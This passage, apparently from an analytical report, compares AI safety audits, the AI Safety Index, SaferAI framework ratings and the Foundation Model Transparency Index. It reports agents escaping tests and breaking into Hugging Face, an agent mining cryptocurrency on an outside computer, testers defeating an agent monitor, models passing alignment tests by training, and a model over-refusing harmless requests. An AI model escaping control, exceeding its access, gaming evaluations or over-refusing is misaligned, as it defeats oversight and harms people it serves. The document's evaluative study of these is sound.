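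Large firms such as Accenture could supply the people, but it is less certain that they have the expertise. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests would help with the shortage, because less experienced auditors could run them and others could check the results. Specialists could then concentrate on questions that have no standard test.

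The shortage also affects who writes the rules. Staff from METR, Apollo, Transluce and the AI Underwriting Company are among the many contributors to the paper that proposed the assurance levels, and all four organizations could gain work if companies adopted the levels. This is hard to avoid in a small field, and the recommendations look sensible. But a regulator adopting the levels should also consult people who don't sell or perform audits.

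### Box-ticking

Audits can become routine, and companies can learn to satisfy the list of requirements without becoming safer. Brundage and colleagues warn of this and want auditors to choose their own measures and widen their scope when they find something unexpected.

OpenAI's monitoring shows why that freedom matters. The company would have passed a checklist item on whether it monitors its internal agents. But when one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring system, they found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR has not verified this. A good standard would require someone to repeat the attack to check the fixes.

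Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators in the Hugging Face case, makes a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that anyone could verify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to pass such tests, so an auditor could confirm the score and still learn little about the risk.

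Cotra instead proposes publishing more of the evidence, so that many researchers can argue about what it means and gradually develop better standards. Financial auditors can work largely in private because accountants mostly agree on how to measure profit, but when AI evaluators work in private, the public gets opinions that aren't based on a shared method.

This is a strong argument against treating any current audit as a safety certificate. It is a weaker argument against embedding assessors, because they can establish plain facts before the science of AI risk is settled, such as whether a monitor was switched on or whether a private estimate matched the public one. METR, for example, was able to notice that 1.97 is very close to two.

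## The AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies, mostly using public evidence, whereas embedded assessors study one company at a time and can see some of its private records. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technology, especially AI. The index grades each company from A+ to F. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, in the fourth edition (Summer 2026), which was published in July.

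According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), competition often rewards profit over safety. The institute hopes the index will counter this pressure by putting companies' reputations at stake.

### From evidence to grades

The Summer 2026 edition covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and the French company Mistral. The institute chose them mainly for the capability of their models, but it also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

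The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, each a single question or criterion, in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators): which dangerous capabilities a company tests for, and whether outsiders check the results.
- Current harms (9): how its models do on safety benchmarks, how it handles incidents, and how it protects users.
- Safety frameworks (4): how good its published policy for managing severe risks is.
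- Existential safety (4): whether it has a plan, and does research, for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4): its legal structure and its protections for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10): how open it is about its models, incidents and lobbying.

In April the institute also sent each company a survey of 35 questions about matters companies seldom publish, such as their whistleblowing rules and their ties to outside evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but xAI, which had answered before, did not.

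Seven reviewers, most of them AI professors, received the evidence on 3 June. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The grades follow absolute standards, so every company could get an A. For current harms, an A requires "no meaningful safety failures" and an F means widespread ones. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score.

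The Future of Life Institute let reviewers weight the indicators within a domain however they liked, so that they could emphasise what they considered most critical. This seems reasonable, since a fixed formula might give a missing watermark the same weight as a death. But without fixed weights, a company can't work out how much a particular improvement would raise its grade.

The six domains have fixed and equal weights in the total. Existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten, so a typical indicator on existential safety counts for about two and a half times as much as one on information sharing.

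### The results

| Company | Summer 2026 | Winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 2.08 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
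| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 1.10 (D) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | 1.12 (D) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | 0.98 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 1.17 (D) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | 1.02 (D) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | Not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The domain grades are from Summer 2026. Anthropic came first in every domain except risk assessment, where OpenAI was slightly ahead although both got a C+.

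Existential safety was the weakest domain, with no grade above D+. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". The grades had been just as poor in the winter. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) at the time that reviewers found the results "kind of jarring" because many of these companies are openly trying to build superintelligence.

Anthropic's overall score barely changed from winter to summer, although four of its six domain grades rose and two fell. The biggest drop was in risk assessment, where both Anthropic and OpenAI went from B to C+. Reviewers complained that no company had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people do harm, and that almost none had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. The survey asked for more detail than before about companies' financial ties to their evaluators, which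 may have made the lack of independent review easier to see.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. These changes in rank matter less than the changes in score, because only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth in the winter. xAI then lost 0.52 points and DeepSeek lost 0.55, which are large falls for this index.

Some of the changes in scores may have little to do with the companies. The institute added two indicators, both under current harms. Two of the eight winter reviewers left and one new reviewer joined. A new reviewer stricter than the two who left would have lowered scores even if no company had changed anything.

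The grades also predate most of the notable incidents of 2026. The institute stopped collecting evidence about five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI's C for current harms does not reflect that attack.

### Why 2.55 became 2.66

Anyone who recalculates Anthropic's overall score from its six published letters will get a different answer from the institute's. On the institute's scale, which is the one American universities use, a B+ is worth 3.3, a B 3.0, a B- 2.7, a C+ 2.3 and a D+ 1.3. Anthropic's average should therefore be:

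(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 15.3 / 6 = 2.55

The published score is 2.66, probably because the institute averages the domain scores before rounding each one down to a letter grade. A domain score of 2.65, for example, would appear as a C+, which a reader would count as 2.3. If the grades are rounded down, Anthropic's could represent any overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.90, which includes 2.66.

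The other eight companies fit this explanation too. Each of the nine published scores is higher than the average of that company's letter grades, by between 0.06 points for Google DeepMind and 0.31 for Z.ai. If the institute rounded to the nearest letter, some of the gaps should be negative. Z.ai has the largest gap because it has three Fs, and an F can stand for any score from 0 to just under 0.7.

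The institute also rounds down the overall grades. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI's 2.31 in the winter was a C+ and its 2.28 in the summer was a C. If four reviewers graded OpenAI on governance, a B instead of a C from one of them would have raised the domain score by 0.25 and the overall score by about 0.04, enough to keep the C+. The institute lists the 2.28 as a C in its table but as a C+ in its written results.

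If the institute rounded grades to the nearest letter instead of down, six of the nine companies would get a higher grade. Anthropic would get a B- and OpenAI a C+, while xAI and DeepSeek would move up to a D-, leaving Mistral as the only company with an F. One of the institute's key findings, that three companies failed (one each from the United States, China and Europe), therefore depends on rounding down.

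Neither rule is wrong, but the numerical scores are more informative than the letters. They show that OpenAI hardly changed and that Anthropic is much closer to a B- than Google DeepMind is to a C+.

### What the index takes from SaferAI

The four indicators on safety frameworks come from SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in risk management. They cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and decides what is acceptable, how it reduces them, and who is responsible. SaferAI also gave the institute its underlying evidence, but the institute left the grades to its own reviewers.

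SaferAI publishes more detailed ratings of its own. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores range from 0%, if the framework doesn't mention the criterion, to 100%, if it meets the highest possible standard. The criteria are grouped into four areas of equal weight, though some criteria count for more than others. One or two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. SaferAI published the relevant quotations, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

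The scores were low:

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Amazon, Microsoft | 18% |
| NVIDIA, xAI | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

A score of 34% is less bad than it sounds, because the benchmark is deliberately ambitious and those older industries have had decades to develop their practices. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies have already managed. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework combining the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median of 18%. The gap was widest for governance, where the best provisions together would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Governance may be the easiest area to improve, because companies can copy arrangements such as a chief risk officer from other industries without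 solving new technical problems.

Every company was weak at analysing risks. Their best provisions combined would score only 28%, partly because companies use words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. No company committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody had thought of.

Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI doesn't mean much. If all the criteria counted equally, raising three of OpenAI's scores from 25% to 50% would have put OpenAI ahead. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

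The ratings cover what companies have promised, which they don't always do. xAI, for example, committed to sharing its test results and then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. SaferAI also checks only that a framework includes a process, so a company can score well for setting a danger threshold even if it is much too high. SaferAI marks down phrases such as "we may consider", which is a sensible way to discourage promises too vague to break.

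These scores are also getting old. SaferAI assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so some of the scores have probably changed.

### The new indicator on incidents

One of the two indicators added in 2026 covers major safety incidents and how the company responded, and the other covers military use of AI. The table lists the main cases reviewers saw for the incident indicator. Several are allegations that the companies dispute.

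| Company | Incident | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hackers, allegedly working for the Chinese state, used Claude against about 30 targets | Banned the accounts, alerted those affected and published a report |
| Anthropic | The US military may have used Claude in a strike on a school in Minab, Iran | Neither confirmed nor denied it |
| OpenAI | A ChatGPT user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, after staff had reportedly urged OpenAI to warn the police | Had only banned the account; later apologised and relaxed its criteria for contacting police |
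| Google DeepMind | A father alleged that Gemini drove his adult son to suicide | Replied that Gemini had repeatedly referred the man to a crisis line |
| Meta | Court filings alleged that Mark Zuckerberg approved letting minors use romantic chatbots | Called this inaccurate and selective |
| xAI | Grok made about three million sexualised images in under two weeks, about 23,000 of them depicting children | Blamed users, then added restrictions that journalists could still get around |
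| Alibaba Cloud | An agent in training connected to an outside computer and mined cryptocurrency without instructions | Described the incident in a research paper |
| DeepSeek | An open database exposed over a million records, including users' chats | Secured it within about half an hour but never replied to the researchers who found it |
| Z.ai | A Chinese agency said its chatbot collected more data than users had authorised | No immediate response |
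| Mistral | Hackers stole source code and training data | Confirmed a breach but said user data was unaffected |

Considering a company's response as well as the incident itself is a good idea, because a simple count would mostly penalize companies with many users, and because it gives companies less reason to hide incidents. Reviewers credited Alibaba with having "properly addressed" its cryptocurrency incident, which would probably count as a control incident under the later US guidance. Alibaba's grade for current harms rose from D+ to C-, but nobody outside the panel can tell how much this indicator contributed.

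The cases are hard to compare, however. The theft from Mistral was an ordinary hack of an AI company, and apparently no AI system caused any harm. One reviewer mentioned a $375 million jury verdict against Meta over children's safety, but it concerned Meta's platforms in general, and Meta had tried to keep its chatbots out of the trial. It isn't clear how much the verdict reflects on Meta's AI. The Minab allegation appears under both of the new indicators, so a reviewer could easily have counted it twice against Anthropic.

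The evidence on Alibaba also seems to contain a mistake. The reviewers' sheet lists survey answers under its name, including that it has a formal emergency plan and a 24-hour duty roster, but Alibaba did not return the survey. The answers may belong to Z.ai, whose entry comes just before. If so, the reviewers may have given Alibaba credit for Z.ai's precautions.

### How much the benchmarks matter

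Four of the nine indicators for current harms are benchmarks or collections of benchmarks run by outside researchers. They test, for example, whether a model refuses dangerous requests, shows social bias or lies under pressure. They are useful because the company doesn't control the results.

xAI's Grok 4.3 matched Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on three of the four indicators and did better on the fourth, yet xAI got an F for current harms and Google DeepMind got a C. The reviewers evidently gave more weight to other evidence, especially the sexualised images of children. That seems right, because a model can pass every refusal test in a benchmark and still be part of a product that does serious harm.

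None of the four benchmarks had data for Meta's new model, Muse Spark, so Meta's D- is based only on the other five indicators. It is therefore not directly comparable with Mistral's F, which reflects some of the worst benchmark results.

The index's numbers also need checking. On HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford, Gemini scored 0.87, 0.93, 0.94, 0.75 and, on a test of social bias, 0.00. The average is 0.70, but the institute's sheet lists 0.87, which is the average without the zero. Leaving out the zero may well be correct, since a score of exactly zero on a multiple-choice test suggests that the software couldn't read the model's answers. But the institute doesn't explain the omission in the sheet, and the other companies' averages include all five tests.

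Safety benchmarks can also reward too much caution. Z.ai's model scored the highest of any company's on AIR-Bench, which gives points for refusing inappropriate requests, but the lowest on XSTest, which checks whether a model balances safety with helpfulness. One plausible explanation is that the model refuses many requests, including harmless ones.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its evidence on current harms probably understates them, and advises treating benchmark results as a lower bound. Harms such as chatbot-related psychosis or effects on education are hard to measure and even harder to attribute to one company.

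### Taking companies at their word

The institute can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. It also can't assess some important practices, such as how much a company spends on protecting its model weights, because companies rarely disclose them.

Reviewers who see mostly public evidence also couldn't spot a gap like the one METR found between Anthropic's public and private estimates of how much AI was speeding up its research.

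Because the index relies on what companies disclose, its grades don't distinguish careless companies from secretive ones. DeepSeek might test carefully for dangerous capabilities internally, but it would still get an F for risk assessment if it published nothing about those tests. One could still argue that the F is deserved, because the public has no reason to trust precautions it can't see.

Chinese companies raise a further difficulty because they tend to follow government rules and standards, while American companies publish voluntary policies. The institute therefore gives reviewers a summary of Chinese law. In its winter report, the Future of Life Institute (2025) noted that binding rules, such as those on incident reporting, gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability on some indicators. Z.ai and Alibaba still got a D- for safety frameworks because neither has published one.

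### Seven opinions and one average

The institute publishes the average grade for each domain but keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot tell from the average whether the reviewers agreed. A company would average 2.0 if four reviewers all gave it a C, but also if two gave it an A and two gave it an F. In the second case, readers would want to know why the reviewers disagreed.

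Anthropic's safety framework may be a real example. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, and said instead that it would consider pausing, depending partly on its competitors. One reviewer judged that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet the framework's grade rose from C+ to B-. Other reviewers may have been more impressed by the detail of the new documents, or that reviewer may have given a high grade despite the complaint. Readers can't tell which from the published grades.

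Confidentiality may make academics more candid about companies that fund research or hire their students. But the institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming the reviewers. It could also report how many people graded each domain, which would help readers judge how much one strict reviewer could affect the grade. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's pilot, even two people following the same written instructions often disagreed about severity, and the institute's reviewers have much more freedom in how they grade.

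### An examiner with a cause

The Future of Life Institute has strong views about what AI companies should do, and two of the index's indicators partly measure whether companies act in line with those views. One is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

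The institute includes the statement because it sees signing as a public commitment to restraint. But a company with good safety practices could still oppose a ban because it thinks a ban is unworkable or would favour less careful developers.

These two indicators probably have little direct effect on the scores. Z.ai's grade for information sharing fell from C- to D even though the company answered the survey and its chief executive was the only company leader to sign the statement. If a reviewer weighted all ten information-sharing indicators equally, each would be a sixtieth of the overall grade, worth at most about 0.07 points. That could still decide a close case, since OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02.

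The survey has a larger indirect effect on scores because the answers also serve as evidence in other domains. For example, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblowing policies, but Google DeepMind and Meta got some credit for details they shared with the institute. A company that declines the survey because it would rather not help a campaign group therefore loses points in several domains.

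Answering the survey can also expose a company to criticism. OpenAI disclosed that it had no written requirement to tell any outside body about serious incidents, and that external testing of its model finished only "after some period of broad internal use". The institute recommended improvements in response to both answers. Both disclosures were useful, and the second revealed a problem before it became obvious in July, when an unreleased model did most of the damage. A company that left the survey blank would have avoided this criticism, though OpenAI still got the best result for risk assessment.

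Several of the index's reviewers are prominent advocates who have significant concerns about advanced AI, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. One of them, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous" in a statement the Future of Life Institute published with the results. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest.

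People who have spent years studying AI are likely to be worried about it. That doesn't disqualify them from grading AI companies, but it probably affects how strictly they grade. A less worried panel might have given Anthropic a B+ and Mistral a D, but would have been less likely to put Mistral above Anthropic. The ranking at the top and bottom is therefore likely to be more reliable than the grades, except on existential safety, where people who doubt that there is much risk might not accept the questions.

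Mistral objected to the method, telling Axios that the index penalises companies for releasing models that anyone can download and that businesses can fit with whatever safety controls they need. The objection has some merit, because one indicator measures whether users can remove a model's safeguards, and with a downloadable model they usually can. But another indicator favours downloadable models, because customers can run them without sending data to the developer. Openness also doesn't explain most of Mistral's low grades. A company that releases its models' weights can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Z.ai, which also releases its best models, got a C- for current harms.

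It is hard to say whether the index makes companies safer. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that companies had shown little interest in answering it at first. Meta's grades improved after it published a fuller safety framework in April 2026, though it may have published the framework mainly because of new laws. Scores at the top have hardly changed. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) in summer 2025 and 2.66 a year later. Over roughly the same period, according to the institute's reviewers, the four highest-ranked companies all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models became too dangerous.

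## The Foundation Model Transparency Index, and how far ratings agree

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates AI companies on how much they tell the public. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that people adapt for many uses. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT answer 100 yes-or-no questions about each company and its main model, and each yes earns one point. This method leaves less to judgement than the AI Safety Index, whose reviewers can weight the indicators within a domain however they like.

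*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the index's third edition, scored 13 companies. The average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

The December 2025 edition still seems to be the latest. *What Carries Forward?* (October 2026) used 24 of that edition's indicators to score newer models.

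### How a company earns a point

Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern what went into the model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and how the company released it. The other 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company monitors it.

Indicator 80, for example, covers security incidents. To earn the point, a company must state how to report one, how quickly it will respond, and whether and when it will disclose the results. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI earned the point. It accepts encrypted reports, has security staff on call at all hours, and says it publishes an analysis of the cause within five business days of recovering from any material incident. Indicator 81 has the same requirements for misuse, such as using the model for a disinformation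 campaign. OpenAI gave no answer for that indicator and did not earn the point.

Neither point depends on how many incidents a company has had or how well it handled them. On some indicators, a company can earn the point by saying that it does nothing. For example, a developer that says it has no explicit risk thresholds for releasing a model gets the same point as one that publishes detailed thresholds. This is a sensible way to measure openness, because a customer can act on either answer, but a high score is not in itself a sign of safety.

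The two incident indicators also don't clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face. They define security incidents as outside threats to the model, and misuse as people using the model to do harm, but OpenAI's agents acted without instructions.

### Who writes the answers

In April 2025 the researchers asked 23 companies to write a report answering all 100 questions. Seven (30%) agreed, compared with 74% the year before. The researchers compiled reports themselves for six other companies they considered important, using public documents and an AI agent to help them search. Z.ai did not reply and has no score.

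Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 89% of the 1,300 scores, then settled the rest by discussion. Reviewers in the MIT AI Risk Repository's pilot had trouble agreeing on how severe a harm was, which is probably harder than agreeing on whether a company has stated a fact.

Each company then had a week to respond to its initial score. On average, companies clarified or corrected 19 answers, and their scores rose by almost ten points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sells AI to businesses, gained 19 of its 66 points at this stage.

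| Company | 2025 score | Change from 2024 | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Fell by less than 10 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | Researchers |
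| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | New | Researchers |

In one passage, Wan and colleagues give Anthropic a score of 43 and Meta a score of 28, but only scores of 46 and 31 are consistent with the published average. The companies rank in the same order either way.

Companies were most secretive about what went into their models, scoring an average of nine points out of 34. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI scored at most three each. Only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their model's risks before release and published the results at release. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests of its model's abilities, so outsiders can't tell whether a model was trained on the answers.

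The top three all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the risk when they build a product on someone else's model. IBM also seems to have been good at answering the questions, since nearly all its answers followed the format of the sample answers the researchers sent out. The Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with IBM and Google. The researchers say the partnerships did not affect the scores, and readers can partly check this because the team publishes the reason for each point.

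### Why the average fell by 17 points

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the researchers' own summary, presents the latest change as a decline in openness, while noting that the criteria had changed. Some of the 17-point drop was a real decline, but most of it came from the researchers scoring a different set of companies.

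Nine companies have scores for both years. Eight of them lost a net 46 points, and the ninth, AI21 Labs, lost at most nine. Together they lost no more than 55 points, an average of about six each.

| Companies | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 scored in 2024 | 58 | |
| The nine of these that returned, in 2024 | About 55 | About −3 |
| The same nine, in 2025 | 49.2 | About −6 |
| With the four new companies added, in 2025 | 40.7 | −8.5 |

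The four newcomers averaged 21.5 and account for about half of the overall fall. The average fell by about another three points because the five companies that left after 2024 had scored above average. One of them had the top score that year, 85.

Even the six-point fall among returning companies does not directly measure how much less they disclosed, because the indicators changed too. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators, altered 36 and kept nine unchanged. In 2024, for example, a company could earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for. A company that published the same description in both years could therefore lose the point. Other changes made points easier to earn, such as requiring companies to name only their five largest data sources instead of all of them.

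Anthropic and Mistral also stopped writing their own reports. Excluding these two, the average for the returning companies fell by less than two points, but large gains by IBM and Writer offset losses at the other five, including Meta and OpenAI.

The best evidence of a real decline is that companies stopped disclosing particular facts. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens) but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta said which chips it had used for its new model, Llama 4, but not how many, and it published no technical report for the model.

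So several large developers became more secretive, but the typical company's disclosures probably shrank by much less than 17 points. Wan and colleagues could measure the change better by scoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 questions.

### Why companies that write their own reports score higher

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that didn't averaged 25. The main reason is probably that a company can disclose new information in its report, such as an unpublished organisation chart, that researchers couldn't find themselves. On 59% of the questions about what went into the model, only companies that had written their own reports earned the point. The same was true of 17% of the questions about the model itself and 22% of those about its use.

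Companies willing to write a report may also be more open in general. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that a company can satisfy only by making something public, such as the model's weights or its terms of use. If the reports alone explained the gap in overall scores, companies with and without reports should have done equally well on these indicators. Those with reports averaged 4.6 out of six and those without averaged 3.5, so some of the overall gap seems to reflect a real difference in openness.

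The researchers also missed relevant information when they compiled reports for six of the companies. Their AI agent found some of it, on an average of 13 indicators per company. They added what it found to the reports, but the team and the agent together will still have missed some.

Anthropic did not write its own report but scored higher than four of the seven companies that did, so a company can do fairly well without writing one. Anthropic did discuss its initial score extensively with the researchers, though. A gap like the 13-point one between Meta and Mistral could come largely from who wrote each company's report.

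### Comparing the two rankings

Eight companies appear in both the Transparency Index and the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index. The table ranks them from 1 to 8 on each index, using scores from Wan and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute.

| Company | Transparency score | Rank | Safety score | Rank | Difference in rank (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
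| Google | 41 | 2 | 2.01 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.28 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 0.47 | 7 | −3 | 9 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 1.32 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 0.87 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 | 7 | 0.33 | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 8 | 0.65 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n companies without ties, the formula is:

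ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 18) / (8 × 63) = 1 − 108/504 ≈ 0.79. An ordinary correlation between the scores themselves, which also accounts for the size of the gaps, is about 0.84.

This is fairly strong agreement. Two random orderings of eight companies would match this closely only about once in 70 tries. The result also doesn't depend much on which edition is used. With the Safety Index's Winter 2025 edition, which came out in the same month as the Transparency Index, the correlation is 0.71 for the seven companies in both.

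But nearly all the agreement comes from both indexes ranking Anthropic, Google and OpenAI above the other five companies. Among those five (Meta, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral), the rank correlation is only 0.2, so the two indexes order them quite differently.

The biggest disagreement is over DeepSeek, which is fourth for transparency and seventh for safety. DeepSeek published a lot about how it built its model, including the hardware and how long training took, but little about risks. On the Transparency Index's ten indicators about risks and how the company reduced them, DeepSeek scored two points, Google three, and Anthropic and OpenAI seven each. The two indexes would probably agree more closely about DeepSeek if both considered only safety.

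The comparison also leaves out IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three most transparent companies, because the Safety Index doesn't cover them. If IBM had an average safety grade, adding it would weaken the correlation considerably.

### Two readers of the same documents

Agreement between the two indexes is weaker evidence that their ratings are right than agreement between independent investigations would be, because both indexes rely mostly on what companies publish or choose to disclose when asked.

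A company that takes good precautions but publishes nothing about them will score badly on both indexes. The indexes also share some questions, such as whether a company discloses its whistleblowing policy and the standing instructions it gives its models, so a single document can raise a company's score on both.

*Silent Updates* (2026), a separate scorecard of what AI companies disclose, states that a low score shows a lack of public evidence, not misconduct. Similarly, a high score on both indexes is good evidence that a company is open but only weak evidence that it is careful.

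Shared documents may not explain all of the agreement, though. The Transparency Index's rank correlation with the Safety Index's grades is about 0.75 for information sharing and 0.91 for current harms. If shared documents explained all of the agreement, the correlation should be highest for information sharing and lower for current harms, because the grades for current harms depend partly on incidents and on tests that companies don't control. With eight companies and many tied letter grades, the difference could easily be chance. It could also mean that companies with enough staff and money tend to be better at both publishing documents and preventing harm, or that reviewers are kinder to companies they already think well of.

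Evidence that doesn't depend on companies' disclosures, such as what embedded assessors find in internal records, would be a better test of the ratings. Another test is whether highly rated companies have fewer incidents.

### Do high ratings predict fewer incidents?

Axios reported the Safety Index's results on 7 July 2026. OpenAI had the highest score for risk assessment, which the Future of Life Institute attributed to its broader set of tests and its work with a range of outside testers. The next day, OpenAI's agents began escaping from a test, and within a week they had broken into Hugging Face.

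This is weak evidence against the index. OpenAI's grade for risk assessment was only a C+, and the institute had already urged the company to assess models before using them widely internally. The incident also happened during a test of a dangerous capability. A company that runs more of these tests will probably get a better grade for risk assessment, but there are more chances for a test to go wrong.

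Even an excellent rating can't rule out an incident. Suppose a company with good safety practices has a 10% chance of a serious incident each year, while one with poor practices has a 30% chance. A rating that perfectly separated the two would be very useful, but among three good companies, at least one would still have a serious incident in about 27% of years (1 − 0.9³).

Looking at more incidents doesn't settle the question either. The four highest-rated companies in the Safety Index have all reported that their models escaped from tests, so on this evidence a good rating might seem to predict more incidents.

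But these companies may run more agents, or be better at noticing and reporting what goes wrong. Companies with more known incidents should, if anything, score higher on an index that rewards disclosure. Lower-rated companies have also had serious incidents of other kinds.

A fair test of the ratings would compare them with later incidents, using one definition of an incident and counting incidents per task the companies' models carried out. Ideally, outsiders would find the incidents, so that companies with poor monitoring didn't look safer than they were. If poorly rated companies had twice the true incident rate of well-rated ones and both groups carried out the same number of tasks, researchers would need about 70 incidents for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

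There may well be 70 incidents to study before long, but the number of tasks will be harder to obtain. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies published detailed usage figures for its main model.

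## Whether competing firms can agree on common standards

Outsiders can compare AI companies' safety fairly only if the companies record incidents in the same way. Companies could agree to do this without waiting for a law. They have made several voluntary agreements about safety since 2023, but none is known to include a common definition of an incident.

| Attempt | Who joined | What they agreed to do | Can outsiders compare the results? | What happens on a breach |
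|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-company tests, 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Test each other's models and publish the findings | Only roughly | No penalty announced |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Share information about threats and weaknesses | No, because it stays private | Not public |
| MLCommons benchmark, 2024 | Companies, universities and civil society groups | Grade chatbots on the same questions | Yes, for the harms it covers | Companies promise no particular grade |
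| G7 Hiroshima reporting, 2025 | 20 organisations in the first round | Answer the same questionnaire | Answers, but not performance | No penalty |
| White House accord, 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Strengthen internal controls and use outside auditors | Not yet | No enforcement mechanism announced |

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

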